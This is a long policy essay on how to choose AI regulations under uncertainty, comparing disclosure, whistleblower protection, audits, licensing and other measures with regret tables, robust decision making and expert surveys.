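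This is especially valuable if a rule might do harm. Suppose that the rule in the example, if the danger is real, is equally likely to yield 150 or to do 50 units of damage. Its average benefit is still 50, so acting now is still worth 5. If waiting reveals only whether the danger is real, it is worth 12q, as before. If it also reveals whether the rule works, it is worth:

0.3 × 0.5 × q × (150 − 10) = 21q

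Waiting then beats acting now if q is above about 24%, instead of 42%. But a government gets the larger value only if it finds out what the rule would do, for example by trying it on a small scale, studying places with similar rules, or looking for ways it could fail.

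## How to test whether a measure could backfire

Looking for ways a rule could fail before passing it is far better than finding out afterward. Critics of AI regulation have already described most of the common failures, so an advocate can check a proposal against each one, then compare how it and the alternatives would perform in several possible futures.

### Six routes to harm

A rule can entrench large firms if small ones cannot afford to comply. Green-Lowe uses a 2012 case to argue that people often dispute whether an industry has captured its regulator. That year, the US government shut down much of the Chinatown bus industry, which competed with companies such as Greyhound. A writer at the libertarian magazine *Reason* blamed politically connected rivals and said the charges were largely fabricated. But federal safety officials had found that the buses had seven times the normal rate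 of fatal accidents.

His better reply is that a company spending $1 billion on computing power can afford a $1 million audit, which adds only 0.1% to the bill. That holds for audits of the largest models, but the main burdens of a licence may be months of delay and the risk of refusal, which an established company can survive more easily than a new one. CAIP's own bill included safeguards against regulatory capture, such as a duty to publish every exception the agency granted.

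Strict rules might also move AI development abroad. American export controls on computers in the 1990s sent some business to foreign competitors even though the American companies didn't move. Green-Lowe replies that AI companies already pay high rents and taxes to stay in places like Silicon Valley, and he quotes Amodei calling their threats to leave "just theater". If a rule covers everyone who sells AI in the United States, a company that moves abroad can escape it only by giving up its American customers.

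But investment can move even if the company stays. Readers of Green-Lowe's post pointed out that new data centres could go elsewhere, and that American cloud providers might offer DeepSeek's models instead of training their own. A reporting duty probably costs too little to affect such decisions, but a cap on the size of American training runs might well affect them. Green-Lowe would weaken any rule that provoked a credible threat to leave, which limits the damage but also rewards companies for making threats.

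Warning people about a dangerous technology can speed up a race to build it. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off an enormously powerful chain reaction. As Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recount in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), he vowed to tell nobody. But when war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb, which started Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a similar pattern in AI policy, where worry about what China might do with AGI led American policymakers not only to restrict chip exports but also to support their own companies' pursuit of AGI.

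Green-Lowe thinks sensible rules would help the United States stay ahead by preventing needless transfers of technology, and that a small loss of American influence would be worth accepting. This is convincing for whistleblower protection, which threatens no foreign government and hardly slows anyone down, but less so for a licensing system that delays models for months, because its effect depends on how close and how careless the rivals are. Campaigning for a measure can also backfire, since officials who hear that AI is a decisive weapon may build it faster.

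Green-Lowe argues that an insurance requirement or a whistleblower law won't lead to nationalisation, in response to people who fear that regulation will concentrate power in the state or even lead it to nationalise AI companies. He cites two American precedents. President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to end a labour dispute that endangered the supply of ammunition for the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled against him. President Wilson took over the railways during the First World War with the permission of Congress, and their owners got them back three years later. Green-Lowe also thinks it is too late to hide AI from the government, because even Oprah Winfrey and the Pope are discussing it.

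He is probably right about those two measures, but a government can control a company without owning it. Officials who can refuse a licence can also demand favours in return for one. Rejecting a licensing law doesn't remove this danger, since the government took Fable 5 offline without one. A law that gave officials narrow powers and let companies appeal to a court might leave less room for abuse than there is now.

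A rule can also lead people to take fewer precautions because they wrongly think someone has dealt with the danger. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, object that this definition largely ignores how unpredictably failures can spread between connected systems. A developer might therefore comply with the law and still miss a serious danger, while its customers take compliance as proof of safety. The best remedy is for testers to publish what they looked for, what they found and what they couldn't test, instead of just a pass. That is easier under a disclosure rule than under a licensing system, because a licence inevitably looks like official approval.

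Finally, a government may struggle to change a poor rule. Kolt and colleagues expect the EU's AI Act to be hard to amend, though officials can update some key provisions without a new act.

Green-Lowe notes that CAIP's bill would have created an Office of Standards to keep its technical thresholds up to date. He argues that even if the law became obsolete by 2032, it might have prevented an engineered pandemic in 2028. He also expects technology to change faster in future, so waiting would not make rules easier to write. These arguments are good if an outdated rule merely becomes useless, but they don't work if it blocks a better one, as it could if Congress passed a weak federal standard and banned state laws on the same subject.

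Green-Lowe's replies generally work for rules that cost little and let the company decide whether to release a model. He often defends "modest, commonsense regulations", but CAIP was asking for licensing and emergency powers. Someone could accept nearly everything he says about audits and still have good reasons to oppose CAIP's bill.

### When one actor can go ahead alone

People can also cause harm by acting separately on honest estimates. Suppose several groups can each launch a measure, and each will do so if it thinks the measure would help. A harmful measure will then go ahead if even one group misjudges it, though most may judge it correctly. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles an auction in which the winner pays too much because the highest bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the item's value.

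In their model, each estimate equals the true value of the measure plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each group then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the measure is good. If N groups judge independently and any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − 0.841ᴺ

The chance that at least one group goes ahead is about 50% for four groups, 58% for five and 82% for ten, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased. If five groups agreed to follow a majority vote instead, the chance of going ahead would fall to about 3%.

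The opposite problem arises when any one party can block a measure. If the measure's true value is +1 and each of five parties has a veto, there is a 58% chance that at least one wrongly blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, whose five permanent members can each veto a resolution.

Federal AI legislation is closer to this second case, because a committee chair or the president can often stop a bill that most legislators support. But a single state can pass a law that affects developers everywhere, and a single organisation can start a public campaign or publish a frightening result. The curse is a reason to be cautious about decisions that one state or organisation can make alone, and also to worry that Congress will do too little.

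Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should become less willing to do so. They could share their evidence, hold a vote or defer to an existing institution. If they can't communicate, each could act only when their own estimate of the measure's value is well above zero. In a version of their model where the average measure is worth nothing, the best threshold for that estimate is 0.54 with two groups and 1 with four.

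The obvious danger is that people conform too much. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much progress has come from dissidents, and that their principle might have told Daniel Ellsberg not to leak the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, argues that fear of punishment and loyalty to friends already discourage independent action. It also argues, much as Green-Lowe does, that people who oppose an action should point to a specific harm.

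A commenter under the essay adds that a majority may be repeating one person's opinion. This is a real possibility in AI governance, where many advocates read the same few writers. Agreement among ten organisations that rely on the same forecast is much less reassuring than agreement among ten that reached their views separately. The commenter advises thinking independently but checking with others before taking important actions. Checking with others seems right for a campaign that would be hard to undo, but excessive for a research paper about how a law might fail.

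### Comparing measures by regret

Agreement among well-informed people is still not evidence that a measure would work in a future they have overlooked. A more systematic test is to list several futures, score each measure in all of them, and calculate its regret. *Lecture 04* (2025), from a course that covers planning under uncertainty, uses a standard definition:

regret = value of the best measure in that future − value of the measure chosen

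Suppose a government is choosing between doing nothing, a licensing system, and a law on transparency and testing. It considers one future in which AI becomes dangerous soon, one in which AI becomes dangerous later, and one in which the main risk is that the state abuses its power over AI. The scores below are invented. A positive score means less harm than doing nothing, and the regret is in brackets.

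| Measure | Danger soon | Danger later | State abuse | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (40) | 0 (15) | 0 (0) | 40 |
| Licensing | 40 (0) | 10 (5) | −30 (30) | 30 |
| Transparency and testing | 15 (25) | 15 (0) | −2 (2) | 25 |

The minimax-regret rule is to choose the measure whose largest regret is smallest. Here, that measure is transparency and testing. The government can apply the rule without estimating how likely each future is, which makes it attractive to people who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, distrust estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe.

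Transparency comes out best in this comparison, but it isn't a low-regret measure, because it still gives up 25 of the 40 points available if the danger comes soon. The rule picks the measure with the smallest worst regret, even if that regret is large.

A government that is willing to use probabilities may reach a different answer. Suppose it gives the three futures probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. The expected values are:

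licensing: 0.6 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 20

transparency and testing: 0.6 × 15 + 0.2 × 15 − 0.2 × 2 = 11.6

Licensing is now clearly better. If the chance of the danger coming later stays at 20%, licensing has the higher expected value until the chance of the state-abuse future reaches about 36%. People who disagree about licensing may therefore disagree only about how much to trust the government.

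The choice by regret also depends on which measures are on the list. Suppose someone adds a pause in AI development, which scores 70 if the danger comes soon, 0 if it comes later and −40 if state abuse is the main risk. The best score in the first future rises from 40 to 70, so the regret of choosing transparency there rises from 25 to 55. The largest regrets become:

| Measure | Largest regret |
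|---|---|
| Do nothing | 70 |
| Licensing | 30 |
| Transparency and testing | 55 |
| Pause | 40 |

Adding the pause makes licensing win, even though nothing about licensing or transparency has changed and the government doesn't choose the pause. This is a serious weakness, because an advocate of licensing could get the desired result by adding a more extreme option. One defence is that the first table understated the stakes if the danger came soon. But that only makes sense if a pause was possible, because a measure that no legislature would pass should not count as a missed opportunity.

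Expected value avoids this problem because adding an option never changes the ranking of the others. But at the same probabilities, the pause would have an expected value of 34, higher than any other measure, so a government that trusted these figures would have to defend a much more drastic policy. It makes sense to agree on a list of feasible measures before scoring them, and to check whether the answer changes when one is added or removed.

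### Testing a plan against thousands of futures

Three futures are too few for most real decisions. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making, a method for problems where experts cannot agree on a forecast. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) argues that searching for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. The aim is to make better decisions even if predictions do not improve.

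Analysts start with a proposed plan and a computer model of the problem. They simulate the plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and search the results for the conditions that make it fail. Then they revise the plan, test it again and show decision-makers the remaining trade-offs. A plan is robust if it works acceptably across a wide range of futures, even if another plan would be better in the most likely one.

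The US Bureau of Reclamation used this method in a study of the Colorado River that it completed with seven states in 2012. The river supplies water and power to nearly 40 million people, and nobody knew how climate change and rising demand would affect it. The study combined many possible river flows with six levels of demand and two ways of operating the reservoirs, which gave 23,508 futures. A computer model then simulated the system in each one, month by month until 2060.

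One goal was to keep Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. The analysts found that existing policies put water supplies from the lower river at risk if the average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought with average flows below 13 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) The states could then watch for those conditions without anyone having to agree on how likely they were.

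The participants also designed one package of projects to make supplies reliable and another to protect the environment. Projects that appeared in both, such as some forms of water conservation, were good candidates for early action because people with different priorities wanted them.

The plan let the states add projects as they were needed. In the simulations, a manager checked the level of two reservoirs and the river's flow over the previous five years. If these fell below set limits, the manager started the next project on the list. This resembles adaptive pathways, a method in which planners decide in advance what to monitor and when to switch to another policy. In one simulated future, a more cautious set of triggers started projects sooner and kept Lake Mead above 1,000 feet.

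*Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) cites the basin's unexpectedly severe and long drought as evidence that planners face deep uncertainty. The method helped them find weaknesses in their plans, but the simulations do not prove that it led to better decisions than ordinary planning would have.

A trigger could also improve the choice between licensing and transparency. Suppose a testing law introduces licensing only if the tests find a specified danger, and that it scores 30 if the danger comes soon, 14 if it comes later and −10 if state abuse is the main risk. Compared with the measures in the first table, its largest regret is 10, and its expected value is 18.8, almost as high as licensing. If unreliable tests reduced its score to 22.5 when the danger came soon, its largest regret would be 17.5, still lower than that of any of the original three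 measures. But if the pause is also an option, the testing law has a regret of at least 40 if the danger comes soon, so licensing still comes out ahead.

### Attempts to apply this to AI

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI governance has a "robustness gap". Developers' policies have become fairly good at specifying when to withhold a model, but they mostly assume that prevention will work, and they treat each kind of danger separately. Their triggers might not cover a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems, or a model that escapes but fails to improve itself.

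Mengesha thinks planning around a single forecast leads either to deadlock, because people can't agree on the forecast, or to overconfidence. He or she proposes a public registry of crisis scenarios instead. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would state in advance what would make them act and what they would do. The registry's staff could then find gaps, such as two organisations each relying on the other to shut down a system. Companies might have to post bonds they would lose if they failed to act.

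This would be useful even if people never agreed on how likely each crisis was. However, large penalties could encourage companies to write vague triggers, and a written plan may still fail in an emergency. Using drills and real incidents to update the scenarios, as Mengesha suggests, would help.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) also recommends policies that are robust across several AI futures. Kolt and colleagues want rules that officials can introduce early and revise as evidence arrives. They note that existing AI frameworks include ways to change the rules but do not specify what information would justify a change. The triggers in the Colorado study did specify that information.

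Building the model is harder. Engineers understand rivers and reservoirs well enough to simulate them, but nobody has an equally reliable model of how AI companies, governments and future AI systems would respond to a law. Researchers have proposed simulations in which software agents stand in for developers, users and regulators. Running such a simulation 20,000 times would test many combinations of assumptions, but any mistake in how the agents behave would affect every run. The results might look much more reliable than the small table above yet depend just as heavily on guesses.

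Researchers at Convergence Analysis, an organisation that studies AI scenarios, made a simpler, judgement-based comparison of three global strategies. Under cooperative development, governments regulate AI and help trustworthy developers build defensive technology. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies races to build safe, powerful AI first. A global moratorium would slow or stop the most advanced work. The researchers then varied their assumptions about how hard alignment would be and how soon transformative AI would arrive.

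They found that no strategy was best in every scenario. Cooperative development did best if transformative AI was at least 20 years away, however hard alignment proved to be. A race looked better if alignment was easy and there were fewer than five years left. A moratorium was best if alignment was very hard and time was fairly short, and it also became more attractive if transformative AI was extremely close.

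This comparison is little help in choosing a strategy if time is short, because the best choice may be either to race or to stop, depending on how hard alignment is. A government can't hedge by doing half of each. The researchers did find that cooperative development leaves more options open, since governments could later switch to either of the other strategies. An arms race would be much harder to call off. That flexibility is a good reason to start with cooperation, but only if governments would notice in time that they needed to switch.

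The rankings also assume that all three strategies are possible and roughly equally attractive at the outset. The researchers acknowledge that the second assumption is unrealistic, and they judged a moratorium the hardest to achieve. Their comparison therefore shows which strategy would work best if governments adopted it, but not which one an advocate should promote over the next year.

### Futures that nobody listed

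In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves raised the problem that every action has effects nobody can foresee, and that these may matter far more than the effects people considered when they chose it. An AI policy measure can therefore look robust in every future its designers considered and still be disastrous in one they didn't think of.

Adding one overlooked future to the first table, as an extra column, can change which measure is best. Suppose that in this future, published test results teach careless developers how to build dangerous systems. Transparency scores −60, while licensing and doing nothing both score 0. The largest regret for transparency rises from 25 to 60, and licensing becomes the best choice. Analysts who tested 23,508 futures would have the same problem if none of them included this effect.

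One reply is that unforeseen effects cancel out. Helping a stranger across a road might change whom the stranger meets and eventually who is born. But there is no more reason to expect a terrible result from helping than from not helping, so it makes sense to ignore these possibilities. Greaves accepts this reply for such cases, which she calls simple cluelessness.

She thinks it doesn't work for complex cluelessness, where people have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions but no good way to weigh them. Muehlhauser's change of mind about subsidies for American chip factories is an example, since a more careful estimate might still leave him unsure whether the subsidies help on balance.

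A better reply is that doing nothing has unforeseen effects too. It scores zero in the table only because the other scores measure the difference from it. If a government rejects a testing law, it may miss a warning that would have prevented a disaster, or avoid a panic that would have caused one. Cluelessness therefore makes it harder to be confident in any choice, but it isn't a reason to prefer waiting. It also weakens Green-Lowe's demand that sceptics name a specific downside, because a downside may exist even if they can't name it. But a harm that nobody can describe gives a legislator no reason to reject one bill over another.

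People can also make their list of futures more complete by paying critics to look for new ways a measure might fail, including both critics who fear governments and critics who fear companies. If several independent groups of critics find nothing that changes the ranking, people can reasonably have more confidence in it. That confidence should stay limited when the technology is changing quickly, because the critics may all have missed the same thing.

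The most practical reply is to favour measures whose harm people would notice early and could stop. A government can't list every way a reporting duty might go wrong, but it can watch for leaks and excessive paperwork, and repeal the duty if they become serious. This approach gives much less protection when the damage is sudden or permanent. For example, if a report reveals how to make a model dangerous, people would still know how after the duty was repealed.

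## Which measures look safe to pursue now

### What experts agree on

In late 2022 the think tank Rethink Priorities wrote to 229 people it believed knew about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied. Open Philanthropy had commissioned the work to increase strategic clarity. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* reports how respondents said they would feel about money going to each of 53 goals. Asking about every goal can reveal opposition that asking only for favourites would miss. Respondents also described their overall plan for managing transformative AI and estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe.

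Rethink Priorities put the results in a separate folder with rules about sharing them. Its public post leaves out which goals had the most support and which ones some respondents thought were harmful. One of the researchers also later pointed out that the survey predates ChatGPT and the policy windows that followed, so the list of goals may now seem to have odd gaps.

Muehlhauser wrote in an online exchange that unpublished studies of intermediate goals had usually failed to convince anyone who wasn't already sympathetic. People didn't even agree on whether to make governments smarter about AI policy, though some doubters thought this unimportant rather than harmful.

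Even near-unanimous support from 107 people would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because people in a small field tend to share mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, a group of N people is worth this many independent judges:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Nobody has measured ρ, the correlation between respondents' errors, for this field. If it were 0.2, the 107 respondents would be equivalent to about five independent judges (107 ÷ 22.2), and so would ten times as many respondents. Asking people who are likely to make different mistakes would help much more.

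A newer survey has the same weakness. It covered attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk, and 59 of them agreed to publish their answers. Of those 59, 43 wanted more effort on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state. Advocacy and policy were among the fields that attendees most wanted to expand, while only 15% chose technical safety research. But the survey asked about broad topics, so someone who wanted more policy work could have meant a testing institute or a pause in AI development. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people with similar views and recommended memos promoting some of the same priorities. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

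In May 2023, a GovAI survey found majority support among experts for 49 of 50 safety practices for AI companies, and 98% supported third-party audits. But an expert who wants companies to hire auditors may not want a law that requires it.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners. About three-quarters rated model testing as effective against catastrophic risks, while international coordination ranked last. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, supported the project, but the respondents were not a group of activists. Only 12% would strongly prioritise safety over the speed of AI development, and 38% wanted a balance.

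The practitioners rated measures on a scale from "not effective" to "highly effective", so they couldn't answer that a measure would make things worse. Their support makes testing a good candidate but doesn't show that it is safe. To judge that, a government needs to know what a measure does, what it costs, in which future it would do harm, and whether anyone could undo it.

### Public disclosure

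California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires AI developers to publish information about how they manage risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law applies to companies that have trained or begun to train a model using very large amounts of computing power. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties.

Every covered developer must publish a report about each new frontier model. The report must include basic information such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The larger developers must also publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part.

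These companies must also "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a plan for managing such risks, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. Because they must implement the plan, the law goes somewhat beyond disclosure. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty if a company breaks the law (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish a safety plan. Winter and Bullock point out that companies were already writing similar documents voluntarily, so the cost of either law should be fairly low. That cost would rise if many states required different documents, or if a law made companies reveal trade secrets.

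The most likely harm is that companies will promise less. Before SB 53, a developer could publish an ambitious plan and quietly miss some of its targets. If missing them can now lead to a penalty, its lawyers have a reason to make the plan vaguer. Published plans may also reassure people who never check whether the plans are any good. But researchers and journalists can compare the plans and point out weak ones, which they couldn't do if companies published nothing.

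A legislature could repeal either law fairly easily, but a published account of how a model failed a weapons test would stay public. Disclosure is therefore safest when companies publish their methods and general findings but send the sensitive details to a government.

Brookings, an American think tank, sees SB 53 as a way to build the evidence that later regulation will need. This is plausible, but a small company below the $500 million revenue threshold would have to publish only the basic report, even if its model were very capable. The public might therefore learn least about a developer with few safety staff.

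### Confidential reports and whistleblowers

Companies can tell a government things that would be unsafe to publish. Under the Commerce Department's abandoned Biden-era rule, for example, officials would have received perhaps 20 emails a year in total from the companies it covered.

That burden is small because the companies already run the tests. A rule requiring new tests would burden them far more. During the public consultation, OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to what they would report and how often, and stressed that the government would have to keep the information secure.

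Security is the main worry, since a foreign spy could learn about several companies' defences by breaking into one government office. Officials who wanted to punish a particular company could also misuse its reports. The government can reduce both risks by collecting less information and restricting who sees it.

A duty that rests on an executive order, like the Commerce Department's, may be too easy to end. A statutory duty would last longer, and Congress could still repeal it.

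SB 53 also includes some confidential reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services must set up ways for developers to report critical safety incidents and submit assessments of catastrophic risk, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Winter and Bullock doubt that most states have the staff or secure systems to make good use of detailed reports. They would assign detailed reporting to the federal government and leave public disclosure to the states until Congress sets a national standard.

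According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. This spares companies from reporting trivial problems, but it could also keep useful warnings from officials. They need to know if someone steals a dangerous model, for example, even if no one is hurt. Near misses are especially valuable to learn about because they show what might go wrong while there is still time to prevent it.

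Whistleblower protection helps when a company doesn't report a danger. California law already protects most employees of frontier AI companies who report a crime or a breach of regulations. But so few laws cover frontier AI that an employee might see a serious danger even though no law has been broken. SB 53 protects some people who report catastrophic risks, but only those whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer who discovered one by accident might get no extra protection.

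A federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would fill much of this gap. It would protect people who tell the government about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if their employer had broken no law. American railway workers already have similar protection when they report a hazard.

The bill would put little burden on companies, because it wouldn't make them write anything or delay a model. They might face some weak lawsuits from former employees, and a badly drafted version could help people take trade secrets. Sending disclosures to a secure government office would limit that second risk. Congress could repeal the protection later, but should keep it for people who have already come forward.

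Whistleblower protection seems the least likely of these measures to backfire. Its value doesn't depend much on how close China is in AI development or how hard alignment will be, and whistleblowers can expose abuse by a government contractor as well as recklessness at a private company. But it only works if someone notices the danger and is willing to risk their career by reporting it.

### Tests and audits

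Government testing gives officials evidence that doesn't depend on a company's own account, and lets them practise before they have to make an urgent decision. The British and American institutes have tested some models together before release, so officials in both countries have learned how to share sensitive results.

Hardly anyone objects to testing in principle. OpenAI has suggested a larger role for CAISI, the American testing body, and President Trump's AI Action Plan has a section on building up evaluations. But Congress has been slow to turn this support into law. When Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to create a federal evaluation system, people treated it as a political message with little chance of passing, according to Winter and Bullock.

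Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, who heads the institute that ran the national security survey, say in its foreword that government still lacks the capacity to test AI systems independently. They report that experts disagree about whether anyone would detect a loss of control before it mattered. They think better testing could help settle that disagreement, and recommend it over putting ever more resources into the race for capability.

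A test does harm if it misses a danger and officials trust the result. Even if an institute reports which dangers it couldn't rule out, politicians may prefer a simple pass, so the institute needs leaders who can refuse to give one. A government can close an institute quickly, but rebuilding a good team might take years.

Independent audits, the subject of Illinois's SB 315, bring outsiders into AI companies. An auditor can check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether staff follow it. The second check isn't much use alone, because the plan staff are following may be a bad one. Legislators who want audits to reduce risk should make sure auditors can also criticise the plan.

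Winter and Bullock think audits should come after disclosure and reporting duties are in place. They expect the burden to be fairly small if auditors protect trade secrets, and some leading developers have asked for audit requirements. But besides paying the fee, a company needs its engineers to answer questions, and it may have to wait for an auditor if there are too few competent ones.

A worse problem could arise if companies choose and pay their own auditors, because an auditor who can be replaced next year has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could assign auditors instead, or inspect a sample of their work. If legislators require neither, the audit may produce little except a certificate. Repealing the law later could be hard, because by then a profitable auditing industry might be lobbying to keep it.

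Audits are therefore less safe than whistleblower protection, but they're still worth trying on a few large developers. A limited trial would show whether auditors find problems that the developers' own staff missed.

### Security and hiring

If a company discovers that an unreleased model is dangerous, it can delay the release. The delay does little good if a foreign government or criminal group has already stolen the model's weights. Protecting the weights keeps delay useful, and the case for doing it early is unusually strong because nobody can reverse a theft.

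Winter and Bullock want the US government to write detailed security standards for AI companies and their suppliers. The standards would be voluntary, but officials could make them a condition of federal contracts, as the Defense Department already does with some cybersecurity rules. Governments have decades of experience protecting classified information and may know which companies foreign spies are targeting.

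With good security, researchers may lose convenient access to models, and some projects will take longer. Strict secrecy can also make it harder for outsiders to discover abuse, which matters if the greatest danger comes from the company or government that controls the model. Security rules should therefore include whistleblower protection and access for testers. A government can relax a standard that proves unnecessary, so a mistake here would probably be temporary.

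Voluntary standards also avoid a dispute over models whose weights are public. Requiring every developer to keep its weights secret would ban such models, which is a much more controversial policy. A company that plans to publish a model might still want to protect it until testing is complete.

Better government hiring improves nearly everything else on the list, because governments need skilled staff to read the reports, run the tests and supervise the auditors. Private companies can pay AI experts many times what a government can. Winter and Bullock suggest higher pay, faster hiring and a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. They also suggest making it easier to borrow staff from companies and, in the EU, resisting pressure to recruit in proportion to each country's population.

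There is plenty of evidence that governments need the help. Brandt and Segal surveyed 350 foreign policy experts for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The experts disagreed about almost everything but agreed that no one was prepared to govern the AI capabilities that could arrive.

When governments recruit from AI safety organisations, they take people from a field with few to spare. Attendees at the Summit on Existential Security broadly agreed that AI safety work is short of talent more than money. Such hiring may still be worthwhile, but it benefits society less than it benefits the agency. Staff who come from AI companies may also hope to return, which could make them reluctant to upset a future employer. Rules on conflicts of interest can help, but if they are too strict, the best candidates won't apply.

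Agencies can reduce their staff later if AI progress stalls. Some of the money would have been wasted, but that would do far less damage than a bad restriction on a useful technology.

### Measures that could help or harm

It is much harder to say whether export controls, licensing or a single national AI project would reduce risk. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, argue that the choice of policy goals depends greatly on how one thinks the world can get through the transition to powerful AI. They consider three dangers: a takeover by misaligned AI, a war caused by competition over AI, and a small group using AI to gain enormous power. A policy that reduces one of these can increase another.

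The best argument for controls on chip exports is that they could make other safety measures less risky. A licensing law might backfire if careless foreign rivals are close behind. If rivals can't buy enough advanced chips, the United States has more room to slow down and test its models. Chips are also physical objects made by a few companies, so a government can control them more easily than ideas.

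But an American lead helps only if developers use some of it for safety, and they might use it all to build more powerful systems. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, and the factories it builds would remain even if the United States lifted the controls. The controls could also make an agreement between the two countries harder to reach. In a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, more than half of the practitioners who responded expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and only 7% expected it to lower that risk. A policy that made China more afraid of falling behind could add to this risk.

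Unlike the measures on the safer list, licensing lets an official stop a dangerous model before release, which could be very valuable if the danger arrives soon. Its effect depends heavily on what the developer has to prove. Most models will probably get a licence eventually if the company only has to show that it ran specified tests and fixed the problems it found. But requiring proof that an advanced model is safe would effectively ban such models if nobody knows how to prove it.

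Winter and Bullock oppose the stricter version. They argue that research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states, and that powerful AI might prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic. Those are serious objections to an indefinite ban in a few democracies, but less persuasive against a delay of several weeks to fix a known fault.

Support for regulation in general doesn't resolve this dispute. Of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity part of the practitioners' survey, 93% wanted some kind of regulatory standard. But 36% preferred a mixture of federal and industry rules, 31% preferred separate standards for each industry, and only 26% wanted mandatory federal requirements across the economy.

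Putting all frontier development into a single national project is the biggest gamble. It would end the race between domestic companies and leave the government with fewer sites to guard. Its leaders could also slow down without worrying that another American company would overtake them. Someone who mainly fears a rushed release might find this very attractive.

Someone who fears tyranny would see a government takeover of frontier AI development as a disaster, since a few officials would control the most powerful technology in the country. Other countries might assume the project was military and start their own. Safety could also suffer, because a single mistaken decision would affect every frontier model. Restoring a competitive industry would be extremely difficult once the companies had lost their staff and computers to the government.

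A government doesn't have to decide on such a project today. Winter and Bullock argue that better information and staff would help officials run one competently if it became necessary, and might also give them enough good alternatives to avoid needing one.

| Measure | What it does | Main cost | When it would do harm | Can a government undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Lets outsiders compare safety plans and results | Paperwork and some lost secrets | Companies promise less, or reports help dangerous people | Yes, except for information already published |
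| Confidential reporting | Gives officials test results and security details | Very little if the tests already exist | Spies steal the reports or officials misuse them | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Helps staff report hidden dangers | Some weak lawsuits | People use it as cover for taking trade secrets | Yes |
| Government testing | Gives officials their own evidence | Public money and scarce experts | Officials trust a test that missed a danger | Yes, but a good team is slow to rebuild |
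| Independent audits | Check a company's plan and whether staff follow it | Fees, staff time and possible delays | Lenient auditors approve weak plans | Yes, though auditors may resist |
| Security for model weights | Makes theft harder | Engineering work and slower research | Secrecy hides abuse by a company or state | Yes |
| Better hiring | Helps a government use its information and powers | Salaries and staff lost by other organisations | Officials favour past or future employers | Yes |
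| Export controls | Limit rivals' computing power | Lost sales and worse relations | Rivals build their own chips, or a treaty fails | Only partly |
| Licensing | Lets officials stop a release | Delays and lost investment | Careless rivals overtake, or officials abuse the power | Only partly |
| Single national project | Puts frontier AI under one authority | Enormous public spending | A small group seizes power, or rivals start a race | Probably not |

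### Whether the safe measures do too little

The first seven measures in the table look safer partly because they leave companies free to do almost anything they could do before. A critic could say that these measures are unlikely to cause harm but can only warn of it, not stop it.

Some expert forecasts support this complaint. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see how the group answered and then revise their own. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. They still gave several risks a chance of 10% or more when they assumed that people would take pragmatic steps to reduce them.

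It's reasonable to conclude from the study that experts expect modest measures to leave a lot of danger, but not to rely on the exact percentages. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks overlap, so the figure implied by the answers would be lower, but probably still very high. The study also counts financial losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, so many of these events would be far less serious than human extinction.

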